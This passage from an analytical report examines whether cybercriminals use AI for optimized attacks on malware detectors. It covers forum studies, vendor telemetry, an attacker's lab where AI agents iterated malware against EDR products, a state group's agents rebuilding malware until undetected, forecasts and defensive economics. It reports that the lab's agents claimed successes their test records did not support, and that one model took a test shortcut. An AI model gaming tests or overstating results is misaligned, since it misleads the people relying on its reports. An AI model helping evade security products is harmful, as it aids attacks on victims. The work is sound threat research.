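Much of this evidence dates from when AI agents were far weaker than they are now. Hughes and colleagues therefore extended the collection to July 10, 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for the update.

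The main change was that forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers from January, around the same time as legitimate software developers. They used it overwhelmingly for the generic programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then complained that nobody would pay for them. Hughes and colleagues still found no evidence of major disruption on the technical side of cybercrime.

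Forum users remained preoccupied with getting around the models' safety training. Since late 2024, they had complained that new tricks were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most, and by 2026 the tricks had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards are a real obstacle. In BypassGym, however, agents running on cheap models rarely refused to write programs that evade antivirus products, so safeguards probably explain only part of what the forums lack.

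Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes sellers on criminal forums offering access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and a known criminal recruiter looking for a prompt engineer. It also describes an advertisement for a packer called PolyEngine, which mentioned Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Packers of this kind make each copy of a program look different, a technique malware authors have used for decades. Sophos thinks sellers mention AI partly to look modern. Other forum members dismissed AI or worried that it would take their malware-writing work.

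The two accounts differ on how much is for sale, since Hughes and colleagues found only trivial products made with AI. But neither describes anyone selling an optimized attack on a security classifier. A seller who had one would have had good reason to advertise it, because AI was fashionable and customers were already paying for disguise tools.

### The malware found on customers' computers

Security products record what reaches their customers' computers, including malware that nobody discusses on public forums. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI from the company's own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. Twelve of them (3%) had appeared on computers protected by the company's EDR product, which raised an alert for every one.

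Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Some of the demonstrations could not have earned money, because they demanded ransom at a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw.

The twelve also have less to do with AI than the title suggests:

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI |
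|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe finder | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords and other data | 1 | Arrived through a chain of infection that used AI |
| Oyster, a backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 links such installers to AI-written code in general terms |
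| A file posing as part of a Chinese security program | 1 | Arrived alongside lures with AI branding |

The report's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its file list has eight, the number needed for a total of twelve. The variants Unit 42 describes date from the first six days of January 2025. The recipe finder was the most widespread file, reaching more than 50 organizations.

Palo Alto Networks concludes that AI affects how people write malware but not whether products detect it. Its product detected all twelve files, but that is weak support for so general a claim. A product that missed 22% of such files would still catch twelve in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. The eight FunkSec files share most of their code, so five kinds of malware is a fairer count than twelve files. Detecting five out of five is compatible with a miss rate of 45%.

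The age of the data matters more. The report appeared in August 2026, but its endpoint records run only from December 2024 to June 2025, so they don't cover what attackers did with the agents of 2026. The records end half a year before forum members started using Claude in large numbers, and before anyone had published the experiments in which agents got past commercial endpoint products.

Another limitation is that the list of 405 files included only those that somebody had already recognized as malicious and connected with AI. The EDR product records files that it doesn't flag, so Unit 42 could in principle have found that one of these had run without an alert. But the list would miss malware that an agent had successfully adapted to look harmless, as well as malware whose author had used AI without leaving a sign of it. The study is good evidence that the AI malware people publish and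 discuss seldom reaches victims, but it can't measure how often attackers use AI to evade detection.

### The testing lab that Sophos found

In May 2026, an unfamiliar computer registered under a Sophos customer's account began setting off alerts. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reports that the computer held an attacker's complete development lab, including test records. Sophos later linked the operator to ransomware and data theft. The case is valuable because it let investigators see how an attacker made his malware, when they usually see only the malware he sends out.

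The lab existed to get malware past EDR products. One virtual machine ran Sophos's product and another ran CrowdStrike's. A third, the control, had no EDR product, which would let the attacker check whether a program worked at all. The other target was Windows Defender. Sophos's chief technology officer writes that Defender also had its own virtual machine, but the company's detailed lists of the machines don't include one for Defender.

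About a dozen AI agents worked there through Cursor, a commercial programming tool. One, running on Claude Opus 4.5, handled the main operations and set rules for the others. Another tested programs against the security products. The rest wrote documentation, set up machines and did other supporting work. The agents also read security companies' articles about attack techniques, worked out how to reproduce the techniques, tried them and reported the results.

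The attacker defined the agents' roles, and people reviewed the results and decided how to continue. Sophos says that AI mainly coordinated the work and supported the experiments, and played a more limited part in developing the malware itself. The part of the system that explored victims' networks was a conventional program choosing from a fixed set of actions, although it looked like the work of an AI. Sophos found no AI in the malware the attacker deployed.

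The lab produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 evasion techniques. At first, the agents reported that most failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that almost all succeeded against the EDR products. But the lab's test records did not clearly support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy.

There are several possible explanations. The agents may have counted a broken program as a success because it did nothing to raise an alarm. They may have missed alerts that went only to the vendor, or found a shortcut that satisfied the test, as GPT-5.5 did in Claudini. The records may also be incomplete. In any case, an attacker who relied on the agents' summary would have trusted his tools too much. The link to ransomware shows that the attacker was serious, but it doesn't show that the evasion worked, because Sophos doesn't report how the modules performed against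 victims' defenses.

AI's clearest contribution was speed. Sophos estimates that the agents did in days what would have taken weeks by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues call this kind of gain throughput uplift. There may have been little capability uplift, because the attacker could run a lab with several security products and carry out ransomware attacks, so he was not a beginner, though nothing suggests that he knew any machine learning.

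### Why the lab's method was trial and error

In the lab Sophos describes, the agents built a program, ran it against the product, looked at what the product flagged and changed the program. An optimized attack on a classifier needs some measure of which change would help most, such as a gradient or a score. Sophos describes neither, nor a surrogate model that could have supplied them.

There were nearly 80 modules for more than 70 techniques, or about one per technique. The agents therefore seem to have worked through a long list of published ideas and repaired those that failed, rather than searching for the best version of one file.

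Under the broad definition used for BypassGym, a repair counts as a crude black-box search if the agent chose it based on the last test's result. Some of the lab's work probably meets that definition, but malware authors did the same thing before AI, more slowly and on fewer techniques at once. An EDR product uses signatures and behavioral rules as well as classifiers, so a module that got through may have avoided a rule without fooling any model.

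The case supports premise 3 more directly than premise 5. A criminal obtained commercial EDR products and repeatedly tested his malware against them, but he lost his secrecy because the product he was testing reported the malware to its maker. An attacker who had kept his test machines off the internet would have learned less, but might never have been discovered.

### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a government using a similar method. The report covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and connects with Russian espionage, attacked government, military and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the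 malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

This is the best-documented case of a complete evasion loop in real operations. The agents worked with less supervision than those in the Sophos lab, and they responded when malware the group had already deployed was detected. Anthropic doesn't describe the group using gradients, surrogate models or any other optimization algorithm. The group also used a much simpler method. Its malware blocked updates to the security software on the victim's computer, and an attacker who can do that doesn't have to keep up with the detector's retraining.

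A second group in the report, GTG-10007, looked for software flaws in a major security product instead of trying to fool a classifier. The Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had agents examine the product. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own lab. Such a flaw can be more useful than an evasive file because it may work whatever the file looks like. Agents that are good at finding flaws make this approach easier too, and attackers may put effort into it that would otherwise go into optimization.

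The report also describes criminals without government backing. One hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets while using Claude through stolen access keys. He and another group used publicly available agent frameworks such as PentAGI, which automate many steps of a break-in. Criminals do use open-source AI tools, then, but there is no known case of one using the attack libraries CleverHans or ART against a security classifier. The reason may be that an agent framework produces stolen data, while an attack library produces a list of numbers or, at best, a file that still has to get past the real product.

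Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which seems to contradict the forum study. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, whereas Hughes and colleagues read what ordinary forum members wrote. Anthropic also uses "sophisticated" to describe the scale and speed of operations that would once have taken a team. It says that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. They used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software, so they were not sophisticated by the definition used for security classifiers.

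Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that uses AI to change its behavior while it runs. One example, according to Sophos, is PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code. Rewriting may defeat a signature, but the changes are blind unless the program tests the new version against a detector and uses the result to guide the next rewrite.

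A year later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on November 16 that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. In a case from Google's September edition, which CyberInsider summarized, a criminal used such a team to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. The purpose was to collect credentials from many targets, not to defeat a classifier.

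Some other well-known cases are weaker than they first seemed. Sophos lists VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent assembled in six days, and PromptLock, which its discoverers presented in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock was most likely an academic demonstration.

Bitdefender describes a hacking group that used AI in a cruder way to avoid detection. The group had language models write malware in rarely used programming languages such as Nim, Zig and Crystal. Security products are trained mostly on malware in other languages, so they are less likely to detect these programs. Before AI, the group would have needed programmers who knew these languages. But much of the code was unfinished, and one tool could not have sent out the data it was meant to steal.

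The trick exploits the same weakness as an optimized attack that changes a file until it is unlike the classifier's training examples. The group did this by choosing an unusual language, without calculating anything. If this works often enough, AI will have made optimization less attractive by giving attackers an easier way to get the same result.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of a criminal or government using gradients, a surrogate model or a comparable search algorithm to evade a security classifier. The Sophos lab and GTG-20006 come closest, but both used agents to repeat what human malware authors already did.

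### How often attackers ask for help with evasion

The published cases are too few to show how common evasion is among attackers who use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group. It classifies what 832 accounts, banned by Anthropic for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, had asked Claude to do.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
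|---|---|
| Any form of evading defenses | 84.4% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Bypassing, disabling or tampering with security tools | About 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

So evasion was one of the main things these people wanted from AI, which suggests that attackers are not content with their existing methods. This doesn't conflict with the forum study, because people who ask for help with evasion may not succeed, and those who do may not write about it.

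The percentages cover only accounts that Anthropic noticed and that Guru and colleagues had enough detail to classify. Someone who asked a few innocent-looking programming questions would be missing. The categories are also too coarse to show whether attackers used optimization. They come from ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalog of hacking techniques, rather than from ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI. An attacker who had optimized a file against a surrogate model would probably have been put in the same category as one who had merely encoded it.

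### What the missing cases are worth

Attackers could already be using optimized attacks without anyone knowing. A finished file rarely shows whether an AI helped to write it, and a finished phishing page doesn't show whether its maker calculated the changes meant to evade a detector. Sophos could describe the attacker's AI agents only because he had left his whole lab on a machine the company could examine. Sophos believes that attackers use AI more often than any vendor can prove.

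Successful evasion is even harder to find, because the detector that missed the attack is often the system that would have recorded it. An analyst may discover the attack later through the damage it did, but will then be investigating what was stolen and how the attacker got in, not why a classifier gave a file a low score. The most capable attackers also have the least reason to post on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups and that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

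Each kind of evidence has its own gaps:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | What people discuss and sell in the open | Private groups and people who don't post | July 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Whether known AI-linked files reached its customers | Files that nobody has recognized | June 2025 |
| Sophos | One attacker's tools and test records | Attackers who left no such records | May 2026 |
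| Anthropic | What attackers asked Claude to do | Other companies' models and models that attackers run themselves | August 2026 |

The conversations that AI companies can read are better evidence than malware of whether attackers use optimization. If an attacker had Claude train a surrogate model and search for the best change, Anthropic could see the method directly in the record. Anthropic describes GTG-20006 in detail and mentions nothing of the kind, which is some evidence that optimization wasn't used there. But an attacker can run an open-weight model on his own hardware, where no company sees his requests. In Claudini, one open-weight model did as well as the best closed one.

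The lack of reports is stronger evidence against widespread use of these attacks than against use by a few people. A small group can build an optimized attack, use it sparingly and tell nobody. Ordinary attackers, by definition, rely mainly on tools that others make. For thousands of them to use optimized attacks, somebody would have to sell a tool or service, answer customers' complaints and replace the product when it stopped working. Some customers would resell it or quarrel with the seller in public, and eventually an investigator would buy a copy.

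Bayes' rule makes the difference visible. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that ordinary attackers widely use optimized attacks. If they did, the chance that no public case would have appeared by now might be 20%. If they didn't, there would certainly be none. The probability after taking the silence into account is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 8\%.$$

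Now suppose that the same person also gives a 30% chance to secret use by a few expert groups. Such groups would probably stay hidden, so the chance of silence might be 95%, and the result is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 29\%.$$

The inputs are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them. The lack of observed cases is strong evidence against widespread use by ordinary attackers, but almost no evidence against secret use by experts. Hughes and colleagues argue similarly about AI in crime generally. If AI had transformed hacking, they argue, people would have started trading tools, guides and services for it on the forums. People did start trading AI accounts, ways around safety training and the removal of watermarks from AI images.

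This reasoning is weaker for recent events. Forum members often don't give a method away until it has lost most of its value, and security companies may not publish what they find for months. A service that opened in the fall of 2026 could easily still be unknown in December.

This evidence alone also can't show whether premise 5 is true, because the premise applies only once optimized attacks earn more than trial and error. If criminals ignore optimized attacks, they may be slow to adopt a profitable method, or the attacks may not be profitable. Slowness is the less likely explanation, because criminals have adopted AI quickly for other purposes. They started using Claude for coding at about the same time as legitimate companies, and at least one ransomware operator had a dozen agents testing malware within months of the release of the model that directed them. Attackers who move that fast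 would probably also try an optimized attack if someone sold them one that earned more than trial and error.

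## Forecasts of adoption and the routes by which it could happen

People have predicted since at least 2018 that attackers would adopt the methods in adversarial machine-learning papers. Some of these forecasts have passed their deadlines and can be compared with what happened. Many do not distinguish between whether an attack is possible and whether criminals will bother to use it.

### Gartner's 30 percent

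The research firm Gartner published the best-known forecast in October 2019. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Gartner expected that through 2022, "30% of all AI cyberattacks" would attack AI systems with poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial samples (inputs altered to fool a model).

Nobody could have measured whether the 30% forecast came true, because it doesn't define an AI cyberattack. If the term means an attack on an AI system, 30% is a modest figure, since poisoning, model theft and altered inputs are among the main ways to attack one. If it also covers attacks that use AI, every phishing email written by a language model belongs in the total. Three attacks of the forecast kinds would be enough if there were ten cases in total, but almost 430,000 would be needed if a million machine-written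 emails counted too. The 30% also includes model theft, so an intruder who copied a model from a company's server would count toward it without having fooled any classifier.

Later sources misreported the forecast. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021) stated it as 30% of all cyberattacks, which is a much larger claim. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* left out the 2022 deadline, without which the forecast can't be proved wrong. The article also cites a Gartner survey in which 41% of organizations reported an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure, but that category is broad enough to include ordinary break-ins, so the survey doesn't test the forecast.

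On January 18, 2023, less than three weeks after the forecast's deadline, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described attacks on machine learning as "not common today", though likely to become more so. A rare kind of attack can still make up 30% of a small total, so the forecast may have been literally true. But people used it as a warning that companies would soon face many such attacks, and that warning was wrong.

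Microsoft said in a 2020 article that attacks on machine-learning systems were already increasing. Its evidence included the first entry for a commercial machine-learning component in the public catalog of software flaws, and a Carnegie Mellon University security center's first warning about misclassification attacks. These show that such attacks were possible, but not that criminals were carrying them out. Microsoft also complained that security analysts generally considered the risk futuristic. Six years later, the analysts have so far been right about optimized attacks by ordinary criminals.

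A forecast can be scored if it names an event, a source that would report it, and a date. An example would be that by the end of 2028, a court or a security company will have described a service that had at least 100 paying customers and used a search algorithm to get malware past a commercial detector. Anyone could check this forecast on January 1, 2029, though it would miss any service that stayed secret.

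### The 2018 report on malicious use

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen others looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to reduce the labor and expertise that attacks require, so that more people could carry them out. They also expected new kinds of attack, including impersonation with synthetic speech, automated hacking, and attacks on AI systems through adversarial examples and data poisoning. They gave no probabilities or quantities, so only the direction of their forecasts can be checked against what happened.

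Criminals did start cloning voices. Automated hacking arrived too, but mostly after the five years were up. When the forecast was published, spammers were already carrying out crude poisoning by flooding Gmail with false reports. But there was no known case of a criminal using optimized adversarial examples against a security classifier by 2023, and there still isn't. Brundage and colleagues were therefore right about much of what AI would do for attackers in general, but their prediction about classifiers has not come true.

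### The British assessments

Forecasts from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are easier to check because they use the government's standard terms for probability. "Likely" means about 55 to 75%, and "highly likely" means about 80 to 90%. In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

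| Published | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI could generate malware that evades filters, but only with good exploit data to train on | Wrong in the laboratory by 2025 |
| January 2024 | AI helps novices more than organized criminals in making malware and exploits | Forum evidence points the other way |
| January 2024 | Capable groups will almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools | Partly right, but most such products do little |
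| May 2025 | Skilled attackers will highly likely use AI automation to aid evasion by 2027 | Already right |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 | Still open |

The first of these errors concerned training data. In 2024 NCSC thought there was a realistic possibility that some highly capable states had enough malware to train a model to evade detection. The following year, Outflank trained one using alerts from Microsoft Defender, with no examples of programs known to evade it. An attacker who could install Defender therefore no longer needed a large collection of malware.

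The 2024 assessment forecast "moderate uplift" in tools for novices, from a low base, and "minimal uplift" for organized crime. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people who could already program gained the most from AI, and beginners gained little. This is evidence against the forecast but does not refute it, because the forums are not a sample of organized crime.

The 2025 forecast about evasion came true early. The ransomware operator whose lab Sophos found and the group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage both had agents working on evasion. However, the forecast covers only skilled attackers and doesn't specify a method, so trial and error is enough to fulfill it. It is no reason to expect attacks that use gradients or surrogate models. When NCSC listed techniques for attacking AI systems themselves, it named prompt injection, software flaws and the supply chain,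 but not poisoning or the evasion of classifiers.

In a newer assessment, from June 2026, NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure. The Record reports that NCSC considered this "highly likely", whereas Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* both give "likely". The two terms stand for different probabilities on the official scale. Either way, an attacker who can get in through an unpatched machine has less need to fool a classifier.

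### The International AI Safety Report

In February 2026, a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which assesses the present more than it forecasts. The press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says underground markets now sell packaged AI tools that lower the skill needed for attacks. The body of the report is more cautious. It says it was unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication, and finds that AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing methods.

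The claim about packaged tools also fits poorly with the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, which found only a few trivial products. The report bases the claim on AI companies' threat reports, which describe individual sellers the companies caught, while the forum study looked at what thousands of people were discussing. Both can be right if the tools exist but few buyers benefit much from them.

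The report mentions experimental malware that, while running, asks an AI service for code to get past antivirus software. The malware stops working when the provider suspends the account, and in early 2026 capable models were too large to hide inside the malware instead. According to the report, nobody has established whether tampering with an AI system during its development is feasible in practice. The report warns that attacks on AI are especially serious when the system is part of an organization's cyber defenses, but it gives no probability that criminals will attempt such attacks.

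### Why fast AI progress does not settle the matter

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Most forecasters had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were among the furthest off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but the one for Cybench, the set of security puzzles, was 20 percentage points too low. The International AI Safety Report gave breaking encryption as an example of what AI could not do, because it lacked precise numerical reasoning. Claude Mythos has since found a much better attack on the signature scheme HAWK.

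Gartner overestimated attacks on machine learning in its older forecasts, and Brundage and colleagues did the same for adversarial examples. Raising those forecasts because AI was advancing quickly would have made them worse. Two cases are not much of a track record, but they show that excessive caution in other AI forecasts doesn't carry over to forecasts of AI crime.

Todd's evidence does include a measure of adoption. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Criminals have also taken up AI quickly, but they may not use it for optimized attacks, because better AI can improve simple ones just as much. In the earlier worked example, an optimized attack succeeded 70% of the time, a simple one succeeded 50% of the time, and the optimized attack cost $150 more,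 so switching to it paid if a success was worth more than $750. If progress raised the success rates to 90% and 80% and left the costs unchanged, the optimized attack's advantage would halve, and switching would pay only if a success was worth more than $1,500.

Criminals have passed over impressive research before. Hughes and colleagues mention Rowhammer, a way to corrupt data in a memory chip by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighboring cells. Researchers have demonstrated it many times, but it is largely absent from ordinary cybercrime. So is CleverHans, which has been free for ten years. Knowing when criminals will be able to use a method therefore gives the earliest date they could adopt it, but little indication of how long they will wait after that.

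### Two routes to ordinary attackers

Optimized attacks could reach ordinary attackers in two ways. A novice might ask an AI agent to do an expert's work, or a few skilled people might use AI to build a service that novices rent. Premise 2, that AI supplies the skill, suggests the first route, but the history of cybercrime suggests the second.

Hughes and colleagues describe how services came to dominate cybercrime. Early hackers built their own tools. Later, people began to sell tools that were hard to use, and others sold help to the buyers. As the tools became more standard, sellers found it more profitable to bundle the tool with the help and rent out both. Many people who commit cybercrime today have little technical skill and have never needed it. The people who run these services are good at turning attacks invented in universities, companies and governments into a business, but they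 rarely invent new classes of attack themselves.

A simple calculation shows why a service is hard to beat. Let *h* be the hours that a novice needs to do everything himself, *s* the hours needed to use a service, and *H* the hours that the sellers spend building and running it. With *N* users, the service takes less work overall when

$$H + Ns < Nh, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N > \frac{H}{h - s}.$$

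Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sellers spend 2,000 hours a year, a novice working alone would need 40, and a renter needs one. The service saves work overall once it has 52 customers. If AI makes both the sellers and the novice ten times faster, cutting their hours to 200 and four, the service still needs only 67 customers. It loses its advantage if the agent becomes as easy to use as the service, because renting then saves the novice no time. So novices will do the work themselves only when an agent can handle the whole job, including the testing, from a single request.

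The calculation leaves out the risk that a rented evasion service is fake. A novice can't easily tell until his malware fails, and swindlers are common on the forums. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen more people offering to sell access to Claude that they don't have. A seller with a good product must therefore build a reputation among buyers who expect to be cheated. A novice who runs an agent on his own computer avoids the risk that a seller will take his money and disappear.

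### Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios for the lower and upper limits of AI's possible effect on cybercrime. They don't present either as a prediction.

The lower scenario, Vibercrime, is named after "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write a program from a plain-language description. In it, criminals use AI here and there for basic automation and programming, but their business models and the organization of the market stay much the same. Skilled people become somewhat more productive, though they lose part of the gain to checking the AI's code. More beginners enter the market and flood it with poor products that they don't understand and can't maintain.

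The upper scenario, the Stand-Alone Complex, takes its name from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, someone sells software that does the work of a whole criminal gang. A single buyer could run agents that find victims, carry out attacks and handle administration. This would change cybercrime as much as the rise of rented services did. People would still have to maintain the system, and rival operators would compete for infected machines, hosting and customers.

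Under Vibercrime, a beginner's agent would apply familiar disguises, and only the few people who understood optimized attacks would use them. In a Stand-Alone Complex, evasion would be one of many components, and the buyer might never learn whether it used a search algorithm or an old packer. If it used a search algorithm, the buyer would count as an ordinary attacker with an optimized attack within reach, like the renter in the earlier hard case.

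By July 2026, Hughes and colleagues had found modest signs of both. Coding assistants had become a routine aid, as in Vibercrime. The closest match to the upper scenario was the large-scale automation of fake accounts and websites, which still took a lot of human work. The researchers found almost no market for agents that run the technical side of a criminal business.

### Six stages for an imagined evasion service

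The forum study uses a model from the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson (not the Hyrum Anderson discussed earlier) and colleagues, who treat criminal innovation as entrepreneurship. In this model, a new form of crime has to pass through six stages, and most attempts fail before completing them. An example would be a service that uses an algorithm to adapt customers' malware to evade a named security product.

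1. The preconditions have to exist. Here they do: the attack methods are public, criminals can get hold of the products, and malware authors already pay for disguise.
2. Someone has to overcome the barriers to entry. This used to require expertise in both malware and machine learning, along with a laboratory. Agents have lowered this barrier for people with programming skill, and the operator of the Sophos lab had most of what he would have needed.
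3. The business needs a way to grow. It could charge a subscription or supply the gangs that rent out ransomware. Hughes and colleagues find that criminal businesses often struggle with dull tasks such as customer support and turning the proceeds into usable money. Some forum users now give agents tasks of this sort.
4. Bottlenecks appear as the business grows. Each order needs private testing against the current version of the product, and files from the same service may share features that help defenders recognize them.
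5. Defenders have to be absent or ineffective. This is the weakest point, because a security company can pose as a customer, order thousands of files and train its detector on them.
6. Saturation sets a limit. Sellers compete on price, victims' defenses improve, and too many criminals chase the same money.

The testing bottleneck can be estimated. If each attempt succeeds 8% of the time, as with Outflank's model, a file takes 12.5 attempts on average. Suppose that the service handles 1,000 files a day and each test takes five minutes. It then needs

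$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 12.5 \times 5}{24 \times 60} \approx 43$$

virtual machines running around the clock for a single product. Renting them would be cheap. But 43 machines that report thousands of malicious programs a day to the vendor would not stay unnoticed for long, and disconnecting them would mean testing a weaker product. One lab with a few machines was enough to give its owner away to Sophos.

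The market for evasion services may also saturate early. Forum members already struggle to sell the software they make with AI, and report falling prices for programming work. If agents make an evasion service easy to build, they also make it easy to copy, and a seller who expects many competitors within months has less reason to start.

The model was designed for criminals who seek growth and profit. A group that builds an optimized attack for its own use needs only the first two stages. This is another reason to expect skilled groups to have such attacks long before ordinary criminals do.

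### Safeguards and open-weight models

AI companies train their models to refuse criminal requests and ban accounts that keep making them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these safeguards needn't be perfect to work. Tricks for getting around them soon fail, and having to keep finding new ones adds costs and prevents people from building a stable business that relies on them. They suggest tracking what sellers charge for forbidden images to measure how well the safeguards work. The price of a file that evades detection could be used the same way.

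Safeguards hinder novices more than professionals who sell a service. A professional can spend days finding a new way around them and then use it for all his customers, as NCSC expects skilled criminals to do. But if the service depends on a commercial model, the provider can disrupt it for every customer by banning one account, at least until the seller opens another.

Attackers can avoid the providers by running open-weight models on their own hardware, where no provider can refuse or report them. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. If the lag is six months, even a perfect safeguard on closed models would delay an attack that needs their abilities by about six months, plus the time it takes to adapt the open model. The forum members who tried offline models complained that they were slow and much worse, but most of those complaints predate the models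 of 2026. In Claudini, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did as well as the best closed model, so the lag may no longer matter for designing attack algorithms.

Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, which is more practical for a seller with many customers than for a beginner. Open weights also let a skilled person train a specialist model, as Outflank did with well under $2,000 of computing. Once somebody publishes such a model, novices can use it too. A small model that runs on an ordinary computer would help them more than another improvement in the most advanced models.

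### Police action

Criminals have long rented services to test their malware. One of these, Scan4You, let customers check files against dozens of antivirus products without the results reaching the vendors. It ran for years before investigators shut it down, and in 2018 a US court sentenced one of its operators to 14 years in prison. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, a later service like it.

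These cases support the service route in one respect, because they show that many criminals will pay someone else to deal with detectors. They also show the route's main risk, which is that a service gives the police a target that novices running their own agents do not. A service needs a name and a way to take payments, both of which help the police, and its customers can testify.

New services replace those taken down, but Hughes and colleagues argue that takedowns still raise the cost of crime and keep it from growing, much as safeguards do. Arrests also discourage the people a service most needs. Someone who can build a surrogate model and keep it up to date can probably find a well-paid legitimate job, and criminal start-ups have no outside investors to help them compete for such staff. A weak job market for programmers would make recruitment easier, and forum members have complained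 of one since 2025.

### Defenders with the same agents

Security companies can run the same attacks against their own detectors. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the UK's AI Security Institute and NCSC, describes how defenders could use advanced AI to harden systems and detect threats. Defenders have much better access to their own classifiers than attackers do. Agents did best at adversarial machine learning in experiments that gave them the complete model and an exact score, both of which a vendor has for its own product and an outsider usually lacks.

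Retraining shortens the time an evasive file keeps working. Suppose a new variant costs $200 to produce and earns $50 a day until the vendor blocks it. It has to last more than four days to make a profit. If the vendor's agents cut that time from two weeks to three days, the seller loses $50 on each variant unless AI also lowers production costs. Vendors have room to improve, since 62 of 71 successful programs in BypassGym still worked one to four weeks later, though these had never been used in a real attack.

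Defenders also have to make sure that a retrained detector doesn't start blocking harmless software, whereas an attacker can throw away a file that doesn't work. If a product scans a billion harmless files a day, an increase of 0.001 percentage points in its false alarm rate means 10,000 more false alarms daily. According to the International AI Safety Report, defenders also lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which slows adoption where reliability is essential.

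Better agents also help attackers get in without having to fool the detector. The Record quotes the head of the NCSC warning that advanced AI already lets adversaries find and exploit software flaws at scale. Exploiting those flaws becomes more attractive when defenders retrain classifiers faster, since a flaw might go unrepaired for months.

Protection will probably be uneven. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defense by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't. Ordinary attackers need many victims but rarely need a specific one, so they can target the systems that have fallen behind, where packing a file or blurring a logo may still evade detection.
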